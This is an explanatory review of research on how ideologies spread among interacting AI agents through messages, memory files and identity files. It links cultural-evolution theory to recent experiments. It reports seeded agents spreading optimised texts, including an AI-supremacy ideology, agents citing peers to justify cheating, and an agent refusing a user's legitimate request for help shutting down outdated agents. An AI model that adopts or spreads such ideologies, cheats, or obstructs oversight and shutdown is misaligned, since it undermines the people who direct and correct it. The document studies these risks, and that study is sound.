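# How ideologies spread among interacting AI agents and change their dispositions

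## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold and pass on an ideology?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads text and writes a response. A surrounding program then carries out any actions the response calls for, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. When agents read one another's messages and files, a view in one agent's output can appear in another's. Researchers who study how ideologies spread among agents try to find out when this happens, which views spread most easily, and whether an agent that takes up a view then behaves differently.

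This question matters more now that many agents work in groups rather than alone. Sixteen agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). In the AI Village, a long-running project, 27 agents share a group chat and a common goal, and agents leave handoff notes, essays and poems for later versions of themselves (Kozobarich, *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). Agents that belong to different people also interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to products such as Slack Code, which brings agents from several makers into a team's chat channels. There has also been a social network for agents, Moltbook.

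### The parts of an agent

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it knows and how it tends to respond. They don't change in ordinary use, so an agent's weights stay the same even after a long argument with another agent.

Everything else reaches the model as text. The model's context is the text available to it when it responds. It starts with standing instructions (the "system prompt"), followed by the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and any messages from other agents. When the session ends, the context is lost, except for whatever the agent or the surrounding program has saved.

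Agents therefore rely on files. A memory file holds notes for later sessions. An identity file, often named SOUL.md, becomes part of the agent's standing instructions each time the agent starts, so an agent that can edit this file can rewrite part of its own instructions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the identity file as the place for an agent's personality, values and communication style. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running such agents on one's own machine.

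OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* describes which files the program loads in each session. The program always loads SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions. The long-term memory file, MEMORY.md, should be loaded only in the agent's main private session, not in group chats. Daily logs stay on disk until the agent looks them up, though the documentation recommends reading the last two days' logs at the start of a session. By default, the program cuts off any loaded file at 20,000 characters.

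This design makes agents different from the people in most theories of opinion. Classical models assume that each person has an internal state in which influence builds up from round to round. In the *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) experiments, agents repeatedly assessed material about gender and occupations, and they seemed to influence one another only through the current prompt. If that holds generally, an agent can keep a change of view only in its context and its files.

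### Belief without inner conviction

An ideology is a connected set of claims and values about what matters and how one should act. An invented example is "The work of earlier agents has a worth that later agents cannot judge, so no agent should delete it," which draws a rule of conduct from a factual claim and a value. A disposition is a tendency to respond or act in a certain way across situations. An agent has a disposition against deleting folders if it declines to do so in different projects, under different wordings, and when deleting would be easier, rather than just once.

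Neither definition requires the agent to feel conviction. Philosophers had similar accounts of belief well before language models. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is simply having the right tendencies. In the version that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the belief were true. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"* allows that consciousness may turn out to be essential to belief proper, and proposes a separate term for belief without a conscious aspect, which people could apply to machines in the meantime.

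Whether the word earns its keep for language models is partly an empirical matter, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to test it. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 different questions. Some asked how likely a fact was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the model's chance of choosing "yes" had to follow

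$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are constants fitted to each question. Because β is positive, a higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely. If a model's answers had no common thread, no value of *z* could predict them. For the most capable models *z* predicted them well: inferred from one group of answers, it put the others in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. Weaker models did much worse.

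The result covers one-off decisions about matters of fact. It supports talk of belief for the factual half of an ideology, but applying it to values is an extrapolation. Smolin and Wilder also asked whose belief *z* measures. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several answers from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was explained by which line of reasoning the model had started on. It is therefore safer to attribute an ideology to a particular instance, meaning a model together with its present context, than to the model itself. For example, saying that Claude holds old work sacred is a much larger claim than saying that an agent with particular files loaded does.

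### Stated, stored and acted on

An agent can adopt an ideology at three levels. It may state the ideology, store it in its files for later, or act on it. People's statements and actions can also differ. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal yet often reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel holds that such a person is in an in-between state of belief, and that their sincere judgment in the moment does not settle whether they believe in that equality.

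An agent's statements are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents into group discussions of a policy or social norm, with prompts telling 16 of them that they privately opposed it. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 percent of these opponents went along with the norm in public. These rates should be discounted somewhat, because the prompts also told the opponents that they wanted to fit in, and the scoring counted neutral remarks as going along. Still, when YS removed the wording that encouraged conformity, the rates stayed between 52 and 92 percent. Agreement in front of peers is therefore weak evidence even of stated adoption. Questioning the agent in private, in several wordings, both before and after it encounters the ideology, gives better evidence.

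Stored adoption requires text in the agent's own files that endorses the view, not just a note that a colleague holds it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. It scores memory files from 0 to 3, and its coding experiments count only a 3, clear advocacy, as adoption. Other experiments in the paper separately score answers to probing questions from 0 to 2. Even a clear endorsement has no effect until a later session loads it. Kozobarich found that the agents of the AI Village wrote onboarding guides and lessons learned but mostly failed to go back to them.

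The evidence for the third level is a log of what the agent did, compared with what the same agent does in the same situation without the ideology. An agent with the never-delete belief might archive files it would otherwise have removed, or turn down a user's request to clear space. A rule in an identity file can lead it to do either without ever mentioning the belief, so a finding at one level does not establish the same at the others. Passing an ideology on is also an act, but it is weak evidence that the agent holds the ideology, because an agent can forward a manifesto just because someone asked it to.

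### One belief, two agents and a reset

Suppose an experimenter writes the never-delete belief into the identity file of agent A, which makes A the seed agent. A shares a coding project with agent B. When A starts up, the program copies the file into A's standing instructions. The belief is then in A's context, unless the file was too long and the program cut off the end, where the belief was written.

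A has a bug to fix and may never mention the belief. But suppose B proposes deleting an old folder, and A replies that earlier agents' work is not theirs to throw away. A has put the belief in its own words and left out the reason for it, which is that later agents cannot judge what the work is worth. The accumulation of such changes as agents retell an ideology is called drift. B might answer "good point" and delete the folder anyway, which is only stated adoption. Or B might archive the folder, either because it has adopted the rule or because archiving is the quickest way to end the discussion.

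When the session ends, B writes its notes. If B records only that the bug is fixed, the belief is lost with the context. If it writes "A prefers to keep old folders", it has stored a fact about A. Only something like "do not delete earlier agents' work" counts as stored adoption. Summarising can also make a rule that B accepted tentatively read as settled policy later. Agents in the AI Village update their memory after every 40 actions and condense the file when it grows too long, and Kozobarich found that this process keeps conclusions but drops doubts and reasoning.

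After the reset, B has the same weights and an empty context. Under OpenClaw's rules, a line in SOUL.md returns in every session, a line in MEMORY.md returns in B's main private session but not in a group chat, and a line in a daily log returns only if B opens the log. Even if the line returns, B must still apply it when a deletion comes up, perhaps against a user's plain request, and mention it to a third agent for the belief to spread further. Each passage from one agent to the next is a hop. If the belief had an 80 percent chance of surviving each of five points (A mentions it, B accepts it, B writes it down, the program loads it, B uses it), it would get through all five about one time in three.

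### Four reasons why two agents agree

Suppose an observer who saw none of this finds A and B both refusing to delete old files. There are four explanations to consider:

- One agent influenced the other, through messages or files.
- They run on the same model, and each would have arrived at the view alone.
- They face the same circumstances, such as a task or a web page that pushes any agent that way.
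- Humans told them to, by writing the view, or a role that implies it, into their instructions.

Agents running on the same model agree more than most people would expect. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". To check whether a view has spread between agents, researchers can run copies that never interact and see how often it appears anyway. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) warns that a population may move towards one side because the arguments worked or because the model was already inclined that way, so a careful experiment also seeds the opposite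 view.

To check whether shared circumstances explain the agents' behavior, researchers can keep the agents apart and leave their surroundings the same. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a common environment, where one feature of a codebase or website affects every agent that encounters it. The two are hard to distinguish after the fact. In a real security incident that Anderson discusses, agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. But an agent was unlikely to find the peers' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the contact may have justified what the agent was doing anyway.

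Human instruction is the easiest of the four to check, if one can read the prompts. An experimenter can remove the suspect wording and run the agents again, as YS did with the wording about wishing to fit in.

Showing that agents influence each other requires comparing agents that differ only in whether they interact. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) come closest in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They made groups of eight copies of one model, gave half of each group one private brief about a public budget and the other half a different one, and let copies with the same brief talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after. In both scenarios tested, copies that talked shifted more than copies that had the same briefs but didn't talk, by about 0.92 points summed over five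 traits, or roughly 0.18 points per trait.

Zheng and colleagues then had further copies spend the same number of model calls writing alone. Solitary writing produced shifts of 0.69 and 0.71 points over the same baseline, about three quarters of the effect. The remaining 0.23 and 0.20 points, the part attributable to conversation, were too small to distinguish from zero with so few runs. Comparing agents only before and after they talked would have made the whole shift look like their partners' influence. The questionnaire also measured how far the copies moved, not whether they adopted anyone's view, so the study is more useful as a model of method than as evidence that ideologies spread. Because agents that have talked to one another are no longer independent, the study treats each group of eight as a single observation. By the same reasoning, a hundred agents that profess the same creed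 after a week on a shared forum count as one case of a creed being adopted.

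## What do theories of cultural transmission predict?

Most of the theory of how beliefs spread was developed for people, but its models include little about how people think. They specify which beliefs, or which people, a learner tends to copy, and predict what happens when a whole population copies this way. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) used methods from population biology to track a belief's share of the population from one generation to the next, much as a biologist tracks a gene.

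In this literature, a "bias" is any departure from copying someone at random. If people copy at random and 60 percent of them hold a belief today, about 60 percent will hold it tomorrow. An ideology can become more common because of what it contains (content bias), who holds it (prestige bias) or how many hold it (conformist bias).

### Growth and fidelity

Two simple quantities matter whatever the bias. One is the number of new holders that each holder produces, which epidemiologists call *R*:

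$$R = \text{contacts} \times \text{chance of passing on per contact}$$

Suppose an agent with the never-delete belief talks to eight agents who lack it and converts each with a probability of 0.10. *R* is then 0.8, and a chain that starts with one holder reaches only five agents on average, including the first. If the probability rises to 0.15, *R* is 1.2, and the average number of new holders grows by a fifth with every hop, to about six at the tenth. But if the eight contacts are independent, a chain that starts with one holder still dies out about two times in three, so one failed run is poor evidence that an ideology can't spread.

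Doubling the number of contacts raises *R* as much as doubling the chance of transmission per contact. An ideology that has mediocre arguments but requires its holders to preach can therefore spread faster than a more convincing one whose holders keep it to themselves.

The other quantity is fidelity, the share of an ideology's content that survives each transmission. If fidelity is 90 percent, about 35 percent of the content (0.9¹⁰) survives ten transmissions. An ideology can gain holders while losing most of its original content. This calculation assumes that nobody restores lost content, and that assumption matters a good deal.

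### Copying the majority

Conformity, in the narrower sense used here, means being more likely to adopt the majority's belief than someone who copies a group member at random. If 60 percent of a group hold a belief, a newcomer who copies at random adopts it with a probability of 0.6, and a conformist adopts it with a higher probability. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, give the example of a behavior that goes from 60 percent to "say, 65%" in one generation.

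In Boyd and Richerson's model each learner looks at three people chosen at random, the smallest number that can split two against one. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two of them hold belief A, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − *D*/3. The constant *D* runs from 0, for random copying, to 1, for always siding with the majority. *Model 5*, part of an online tutorial by Mesoudi, multiplies each of these probabilities by how often the combination comes up. With 60 percent of the group holding A and *D* = 0.3, the sum looks like this:

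| Holders of A among the three | How often this comes up | Chance of adopting A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.767 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.614. For any share *p*, the same multiplication simplifies to

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

and with these numbers *p*′ = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.6144. A gain of 1.4 percentage points looks negligible, but it compounds. The belief reaches 83 percent after ten rounds and passes 90 percent after thirteen. A belief that starts at 40 percent goes the other way and is down to 17 percent after ten. At exactly half the share stays put, though the slightest imbalance will tip it.

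New ideologies do badly under this rule. A belief with very few holders loses roughly a fraction *D* of them each round, so one that starts at 1 percent drops to 0.7 percent. To spread at all it needs help from another bias. A simple way to model that help is to add a content advantage *s*:

$$p' = p + p(1-p)\,[\,s + D(2p-1)\,]$$

The share now grows only if *p* is above (1 − *s*/*D*)/2. With *s* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.3, more than a third of the group must hold the ideology before it can grow. If *s* is larger than *D*, it can grow from a single holder. So among conformists, a new ideology needs either very attractive content or a small group in which it can become common first.

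Conformity can also keep neighboring groups different. Henrich and Boyd imagine two cultures with different ideas about the right bride price, in which 5 percent of each group take their view from the other. Under random copying, the gap between the groups shrinks by 10 percent per generation (the paper gives 5 percent, but both groups move). Under conformity with *D* = 0.5, if everyone in one group starts with one view and everyone in the other starts with the opposite view, the share holding the first view settles at about 87 percent in the first group and 13 percent in the second. Henrich and Boyd give the historical example of the Nuer of southern Sudan, who began to settle on Dinka land after 1820. More than a century later, no Nuer had become Dinka, though many conquered Dinka had adopted Nuer practices. Conformity is not the only possible explanation, since, as Henrich and Boyd point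 out, a group can preserve almost any custom by punishing both those who break it and those who fail to punish them.

The formula describes learners who see only three people and who, as *Conformity in mate choice* notes, can't respond sharply to a narrow majority. An agent, however, may read a complete tally of its peers' votes. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a more flexible rule, in which the chance of adopting A is *p*ᶠ/(*p*ᶠ + (1 − *p*)ᶠ). Under this rule, a 60 percent majority gives a 69 percent chance of adoption when *f* = 2 and a 98 percent chance when *f* = 10.

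### Copying people whom others respect

A learner who can't judge a belief may still be able to judge the people who hold it. Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001) explains why that might be worthwhile. The best hunter in a village knows things worth learning, but luck affects hunting so much that an onlooker can't easily tell who that is. The onlooker can still see whom other people watch, imitate and defer to. On this theory, people defer to someone skilled in exchange for the chance to stay close and learn from them. The theory distinguishes this from deference out of fear, which comes from dominance rather than prestige.

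Henrich and Gil-White also predict that people copy prestigious individuals even on matters outside those individuals' expertise. If this is right, an ideology can spread because its holder is respected for something unrelated, as when a respected engineer's colleagues adopt the engineer's politics.

The human evidence is patchy. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews a study among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon in which researchers asked villagers to name the important men. Formal office accounted for 72 percent of the nominations. Among the nominations for personal qualities, neither knowledge of medicinal plants nor age made a significant difference. But among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation did predict three of four measures of ability, including aim with a bow. Part of the problem is that asking who is "important" mixes prestige with power.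 The same confusion could easily arise with agents, since an agent that goes along with the "lead agent" may simply be following the chain of command. A test of prestige should therefore use a peer whom others admire but who can't give orders.

Prestige also leaves learners open to manipulation, since a respected person can profess a belief without holding it. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), Joseph Henrich argued that learners protect themselves by looking for actions that a person would have reason to avoid if they didn't hold the belief. For example, someone who thinks a wild mushroom is poisonous can easily praise it but is unlikely to eat it. Henrich called such actions credibility-enhancing displays. He used a simple model to show how a belief and a burdensome practice can sustain each other, because the practice convinces newcomers of the belief,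 which leads them to take up the practice. Animal sacrifice and martyrdom would then help a religion spread, despite what its followers lose. If two ideologies have the same text, the one whose followers visibly give something up should win more converts.

### Ideas that people remember, and ideas that they rebuild

Explaining content bias requires a theory of which content people favor, and the anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed one for religion. Boyer argued that successful religious concepts break an expectation people have about a whole category of things, such as persons, animals or artifacts, but fit their other expectations. Psychologists call such concepts minimally counterintuitive. A ghost, for example, walks through walls but still has memories, wishes and grudges. Its strange ability gets people's attention, and its ordinary traits let them reason about what it might do next,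 which they couldn't do if it broke every expectation.

Boyer and Ramble (2001), in *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, tested the memory part of this theory in France, Gabon and Nepal. In five studies, they gave people stories containing invented items built like religious concepts, then tested their recall. People recalled violations of category-wide expectations better than other odd combinations. This suggests that an ideology with one or two strange elements should outlast both plain common sense and an elaborate fantasy. But recall is only one step in spreading, since people can remember a character like Mickey Mouse without worshipping him. The theory also doesn't cover rules of conduct, which make up much of an ideology.

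The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that culture does not spread mainly by copying. *An Epidemiology of Representations* (Sperber, 2005) gives the example of someone who sees a soufflé being made and wants to make one. The learner wants to make a good soufflé, not to replicate the original with its defects. A listener likewise treats a speaker's words as evidence and uses them to form their own thought. *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (Sperber, 1996) therefore treats exact replication as a limiting case, in which nothing changes.

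According to Sperber, recognizable ideologies can exist even if every retelling changes the message, because retellings tend to move towards certain versions, which he calls attractors. Near an attractor, the changes are small and tend to cancel out, so the result looks like faithful copying. *Cultural Attraction Theory* (Heintz, 2018) adds that retellings may move towards an attractor because of psychology or the surroundings.

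A small change to the fidelity calculation shows what attraction can do. Suppose each hop still loses 10 percent of the content, but the listener then fills in a fifth of whatever is missing by guessing what such an ideology would contain. The surviving share *c* now settles where

$$c = 0.9c + 0.2\,(1 - 0.9c)$$

which is at about 71 percent, instead of falling towards zero. What survives is mostly what a listener could have guessed. After enough hops, then, an ideology should say roughly what its holders find natural, and the seed's own wording should matter little.

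Sperber and others took this as a reason to doubt models in which beliefs compete like genes. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, replied that formal models of cultural evolution had never needed discrete units, as Boyd and Richerson had already explained in 1985. Strong attractors may make those models easier to apply. If retellings soon collapse into a few versions, prestige and conformity can still decide which one becomes most common. An experimenter can measure the balance between attraction and copying by starting several chains from different versions of a creed. The more the chains converge, the stronger attraction is relative to copying.

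### Thresholds and reinforcement

The conformity formula gives everyone the same rule, but *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) lets people differ. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a crowd of 100 has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins in, then the person at 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others to act first.

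In symbols, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by step *t*. Then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

and the spread stops once *F*(*r*) = *r*. Changing one person moved the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51 and the outcome from 100 rioters to one. A newspaper would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens, which is why Granovetter warns that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A team of agents that professes a creed may contain few that were much inclined to it, and a team that ignored the creed may have been one agent short. Kuran's model of revolutions applies similar reasoning to people who hide their opposition until enough others show theirs.

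So extreme a result requires people who follow their thresholds to the letter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of joining instead:

$$\Pr(\text{join}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,m(T-L)}}$$

Here *T* is the person's threshold and *L* the share already active, both in percent, and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 percent has a 45 percent chance of joining when only 1 percent are active. Someone in Granovetter's altered crowd will therefore soon join despite the gap in thresholds. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability Granovetter had found. It also let cascades start in groups with too few instigators, and both effects were stronger in larger groups.

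Thresholds also explain the difference between simple and complex contagion. A simple contagion can pass in a single contact. If each contact has an independent 20 percent chance of converting a person, the total chance is 20 percent after one contact, 36 percent after two and 49 percent after three, so each contact adds less than the one before. A complex contagion needs reinforcement from several peers, so the corresponding chances might be 2, 15 and 60 percent. Granovetter had already noted that some people believe a rumor only after hearing it from more than one source.

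A simple contagion spreads fastest in networks where some ties reach distant parts, because one messenger can start a new outbreak there. A complex contagion usually needs more than one messenger, so it spreads better in tight clusters, where several of a person's contacts can endorse the same thing. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026), which measured S-shaped adoption curves in agents, reports that clusters have this advantage only when people hardly ever adopt without reinforcement and very often adopt with it. It also cites a model of human belief in which one mechanism produces the adoption curves of both simple and complex contagions. The same ideology may then be a simple contagion for a listener whose views it already fits and a complex one for a listener who would have to give up a view to adopt it.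 An ideology that requires listeners to give up views should therefore take hold inside close-knit teams before it reaches anyone else.

### Beliefs that build up gradually

Zhong, Japkowicz and colleagues (2025), in *A parameter-free model for the online spread of far-right messages*, argue that ideas don't quite spread like viruses, because a person's beliefs and attitudes build up gradually. Models that sort people into "infected" and "susceptible" can't represent someone who is half persuaded. In their simulation, each simulated person has a score from −10 (far right) to 10 (far left). After each post, a language model proposes a new score, and the program rejects any change of more than two points. The simulated people saw only far-right posts, but their reactions varied with their demographic profiles, and some held firm.

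The objection is strong against an *R* that assumes a fixed chance of transmission per contact, but much weaker against threshold models. Suppose a person's conviction starts at 0 and rises by 2 points with each conversation, and the person starts to profess the creed at 6. An observer who records only what the person professes will see no change after the first two conversations and a change after the third, just as if the person had a threshold of three. Granovetter also thought "contagion" a poor word for threshold behavior, because such behavior involves much more than imitating the last person one saw.

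The objection now applies only to measurement. A study that counts only converts will miss people whose conviction is at 4, who are one conversation away from professing the creed. If conviction fades between conversations, when they happen matters as well as how many there are.

### What changes when the learners are language models

Models of human cultural transmission assume that learners differ from one another, copy imperfectly, remember from one day to the next and live with the consequences of their beliefs. AI agents differ from human learners on all four points, and each difference leads to testable predictions.

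**Near-identical copies.** Copies of one model should have nearly the same threshold, so they lack the range of thresholds that let Granovetter's riot grow one person at a time, although the model's random choice of words still adds some noise. Suppose every agent has a threshold of 30 percent and follows Macy and Evtushenko's formula with *m* = 0.2. If 20 percent of the agents endorse a creed at first, the expected share falls to 12 percent after one step and 3 percent after two. If 30 percent endorse it at first, the expected share rises to 50 percent and then 98 percent. Groups of copies should therefore tend towards near-total acceptance or rejection, while groups that mix different models should change more gradually and settle more often in between.

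A majority is also less informative when its members are copies of one AI model. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a common behavior is worth copying partly because many individuals have each learned something from the environment. Copies of one AI model may not have done so. Researchers could tell agents which models their peers run on and see whether a majority of copies persuades them less than a mixed majority does. If it persuades them just as much, the agents are not taking into account how independent their peers are.

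**Verbatim copying.** An agent can forward a file without changing a word. Even if each hop lost 0.1 percent of the content, 99 percent would survive ten hops. Forwarding doesn't depend on memory, so any advantage that Boyer's slightly odd ideas have should appear only when agents summarize or retell. Arbitrary details, such as the date of a founding event, should survive forwarding but drop out of retellings. Copies of one model presumably share attractors, so their retellings should settle on one version sooner than retellings among different models.

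An agent can spread an ideology only until a context reset erases it. Suppose an agent that holds an ideology meets eight others per session and converts each with a probability of 0.05, for an average of 0.4 new holders per session. If every reset erases the ideology, *R* is 0.4 and the ideology disappears. If the agent's notes preserve it through three in four resets, the agent holds it for four sessions on average, and *R* is 1.6. Letting agents write to memory could therefore make an ideology spread that would otherwise disappear, even if it is no more persuasive. Ideologies that include an instruction to write them down should spread more than equally persuasive ones that don't.

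Erasing an agent's memory between sessions should also interrupt gradual persuasion. If an agent needs three endorsements, three in one session may convert it while one in each of three sessions does not, unless it keeps notes on the earlier ones. This comparison is easy to run, and the gap would be much smaller under simple contagion, where a single exposure can be enough.

In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, which usually ran for 300,000 generations, individuals with useful behavior survived slightly more often, and strong conformity evolved under a wide range of conditions. AI agents have not gone through this kind of selection. They may have picked up human habits of copying from their training text, without the pressures that made those habits useful. Adopting a bad rule also doesn't threaten an agent's survival. An ideology that slows down its holders' work should therefore spread about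 as well as a harmless one, as long as nobody sees the results. If researchers then show the agents one another's task scores, the ideology that slows work should become less common. If it doesn't, the agents are not copying their more successful peers.

Displays of sacrifice allow a similar test. An agent gives up nothing by fasting, and an agent that reads about a peer's sacrifice often can't check that it happened. Researchers could give one group of agents a peer's plain endorsement of a creed, a second group the same endorsement with a claim that the peer gave up part of its computing budget for the creed, and a third group the endorsement and claim with a log that verifies the sacrifice. Learners of the kind Henrich describes should give the verified sacrifice much more weight than the unverified claim. If agents give both the same weight, made-up sacrifices can help an ideology spread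 as much as real ones.

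## How does a belief system get from one agent to the next?

The theory so far assumes that one agent can persuade another to adopt an ideology and pass it on. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with agents that could influence one another only through ordinary messages and files. In one setting, a small team works together for a single session. In the other, agents meet in pairs, talk briefly and then lose their context, so an ideology survives only if an agent has written it down. An ideology that does well in the first setting can still fail in the second.

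### Six agents on one project

In the team experiments, six agents work through a queue of programming tasks. Each gets 30 turns and can send the others private messages. Five start with ordinary instructions and can run commands and edit files in a shared workspace. The sixth is the seed agent, whose standing instructions contain the ideology and an order to spread it. It can only send messages, so it can't write the ideology into a teammate's files.

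At the end, the program warns the other five agents that it is about to wipe their context and gives each one last turn to write in its memory file. Another language model then scores the files, and only a 3 out of 3 counts as adoption. An agent that only retells a story about whales gets a 1. To get a 3, it has to go beyond what it heard, for example by proposing its own conservation measures. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried judging the conversations, but agents sometimes played along with an ideology in their messages without taking it up. The set-up may inflate the scores, because the five agents' instructions told them to log ideas from teammates as they went. Agents without that instruction might write down less.

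The experiments covered four ideologies:

- AI welfare, which holds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration and that people should protect them.
- Whale welfare, which calls for the conservation and protection of whales.
- Country supremacy, which holds that one nation should dominate the world. It came in Chinese, German and American versions.
- AI supremacy, which holds that AI systems should free themselves from humans and rule over them.

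Papadopoulos and colleagues class the two kinds of welfare as benign and the two kinds of supremacy as harmful. They didn't write the seed texts by hand. A language model drafted and reworded candidates, the researchers tried them out on groups of agents, and the candidates that spread best became the starting point for the next round. The results therefore show how far an ideology can get with wording selected for the purpose, which is probably further than it would get if someone just stated it. (The selected texts share some odd themes, such as memory and resonance.)

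The benign ideologies spread in teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 and in teams of Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that Papadopoulos and colleagues used most. The harmful ones generally spread only in the Gemini teams. This comparison is slightly unfair to the harmful ideologies, because the researchers selected the benign texts on both models but the harmful texts only on Gemini. They did so because every attempt to select a harmful text on Haiku had failed, and that failure is also evidence that harmful content spreads less easily.

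In one whale-welfare run with a Haiku team, the seed agent wrote to its teammates about whales and asked each of them a personal question. They answered in the same spirit. It then proposed a joint project to map whale sounds, and a teammate that had started with ordinary instructions sent technical notes for the project to others. By the end, agents' memory files contained plans for it. A project may help a belief spread because agents keep notes on their work anyway, and the belief goes into those notes too.

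In this network the seed agent could message everyone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a two-step network, in which it could message only one teammate, who could message the rest. Adoption was much lower, though the ideology still got through in some trials. Part of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose any advocate converts half of the agents it talks to. A seed agent that talks to all five teammates converts 2.5 on average. If it can talk to only one, it converts that teammate half the time, and a converted teammate converts two of the other four on average, so the average total is 1.5.

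The rest of the drop probably occurs because the researchers selected the texts by their scores in the network where the seed agent reaches everyone. A text could score well there by converting the seed agent's listeners, even if those listeners never converted anyone else. The team results are therefore good evidence that a persistent advocate can convert its colleagues, but much weaker evidence that those colleagues will convert others.

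### A chain of short meetings

The other setting tests that. Each agent has its own isolated workspace, which contains an identity file with OpenClaw's default text and an empty memory file. The agent has to open the memory file to see what is in it. The program connects two agents and gives them ten turns each, which they can use to ignore one another if they choose. Then it wipes their context.

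The seed agent's identity file contains only the ideology. After each meeting, a language model checks the files of the agent that was new to the ideology. If the files contain something likely to make that agent pass the ideology on, the agent becomes a carrier and meets new agents at the next hop. In a successful run the number of carriers would soon become unmanageable, so Papadopoulos and colleagues fixed the number of meetings per hop. With ten meetings and two carriers, each carrier meets five new agents. If five of those ten agents become carriers, each meets two new agents at the next hop. The share of new agents that become carriers at a hop estimates the chance of passing the ideology on at that hop.

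An agent can carry an ideology without believing much of it, so the researchers also questioned the carriers without naming the ideology and scored their answers from 0 to 2. In one question, a user about to shut down a fleet of outdated agents asked for tips for a smooth migration. An agent that scored 2 for AI welfare declined to advise, explaining that it had just read about a covenant among minds that treat one another as having worth.

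When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the texts from the team experiments through the chain, the two measures gave different results. AI supremacy and German dominance didn't reach even the first new agent, and whale welfare lasted a few hops. AI welfare and the Chinese and American versions of country supremacy lasted all ten hops, but their carriers' scores on the questions were low and tended to fall. What the agents passed on had less and less to do with the ideology.

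The researchers then selected new texts by testing them on two-hop chains, favoring those that both spread and kept the carriers' scores up. Some of these texts lasted ten hops with the ideology mostly intact. Others did well over two hops but lost the ideology later, so a short test can miss drift entirely. The share of new agents that became carriers held steady even as the ideology faded.

### How an ideology dissolves while it spreads

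The American version of country supremacy is the clearest case. Early in one chain, carriers told new agents that they ran on American technology and that their autonomy depended on America's place in the world. Some hops later, carriers were passing on a document about how agents depend on the processor type and operating system of the machine they run on. Agents apparently retold "we depend on America" as "we depend on American technology", which then became "we depend on this technology". Each version sounds like a fair summary of the one before, but the last has no political content.

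A chain that started from AI welfare changed in a similar way. Its early messages contained requests for agents to write down a position on AI rights and to treat every agent they met as having worth. The late messages no longer included the position on AI rights. They described a "Chain of Minds", in which each agent chooses to take the next one seriously and records that choice, and they presented this as a moral practice and explicitly not as a claim about what minds are.

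Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons why the ideology changes as it spreads. First, new agents already have an identity file, and many are reluctant to overwrite it, so they mix the ideology with the advice already there. According to the early messages in one chain, AI had better judgment than humans about how to reach a goal, but the choice of goals was left to humans. An agent that received the ideology late in the chain described itself as resourceful and direct, as the default identity file recommends, and was idling until humans gave it something to do. Second, agents pass the ideology on in their own words, and their versions tend towards whatever agents find easier to accept.

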